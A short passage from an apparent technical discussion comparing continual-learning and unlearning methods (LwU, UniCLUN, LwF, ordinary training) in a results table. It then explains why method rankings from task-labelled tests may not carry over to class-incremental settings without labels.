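| LwU | 33.2% | 52 points |
| UniCLUN | 32.8% | 59 points |
| LwF | 10.1% | 80 points |
| Ordinary training | 8.7% | 86 points |

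UniCLUN was 24 points behind LwU in the five-task test but is level with it here. LwF, which was part of the strongest rival in that test, does little better than ordinary training here. The ranking with task labels is therefore a poor guide to which method to use without them. The splits and tuning also differed between the tests, so the labels may not explain the whole change.

Vahedifar and colleagues left deletion out of their class-incremental tests on CIFAR-10 because accuracy on every old task fell to 0% without replay, so a deleted class would have looked the same as a forgotten one. LwU's 0% accuracy on deleted classes during continual learning comes only from tests with task labels. No published test shows whether LwU can delete one old class and keep the others when it has no task labels.
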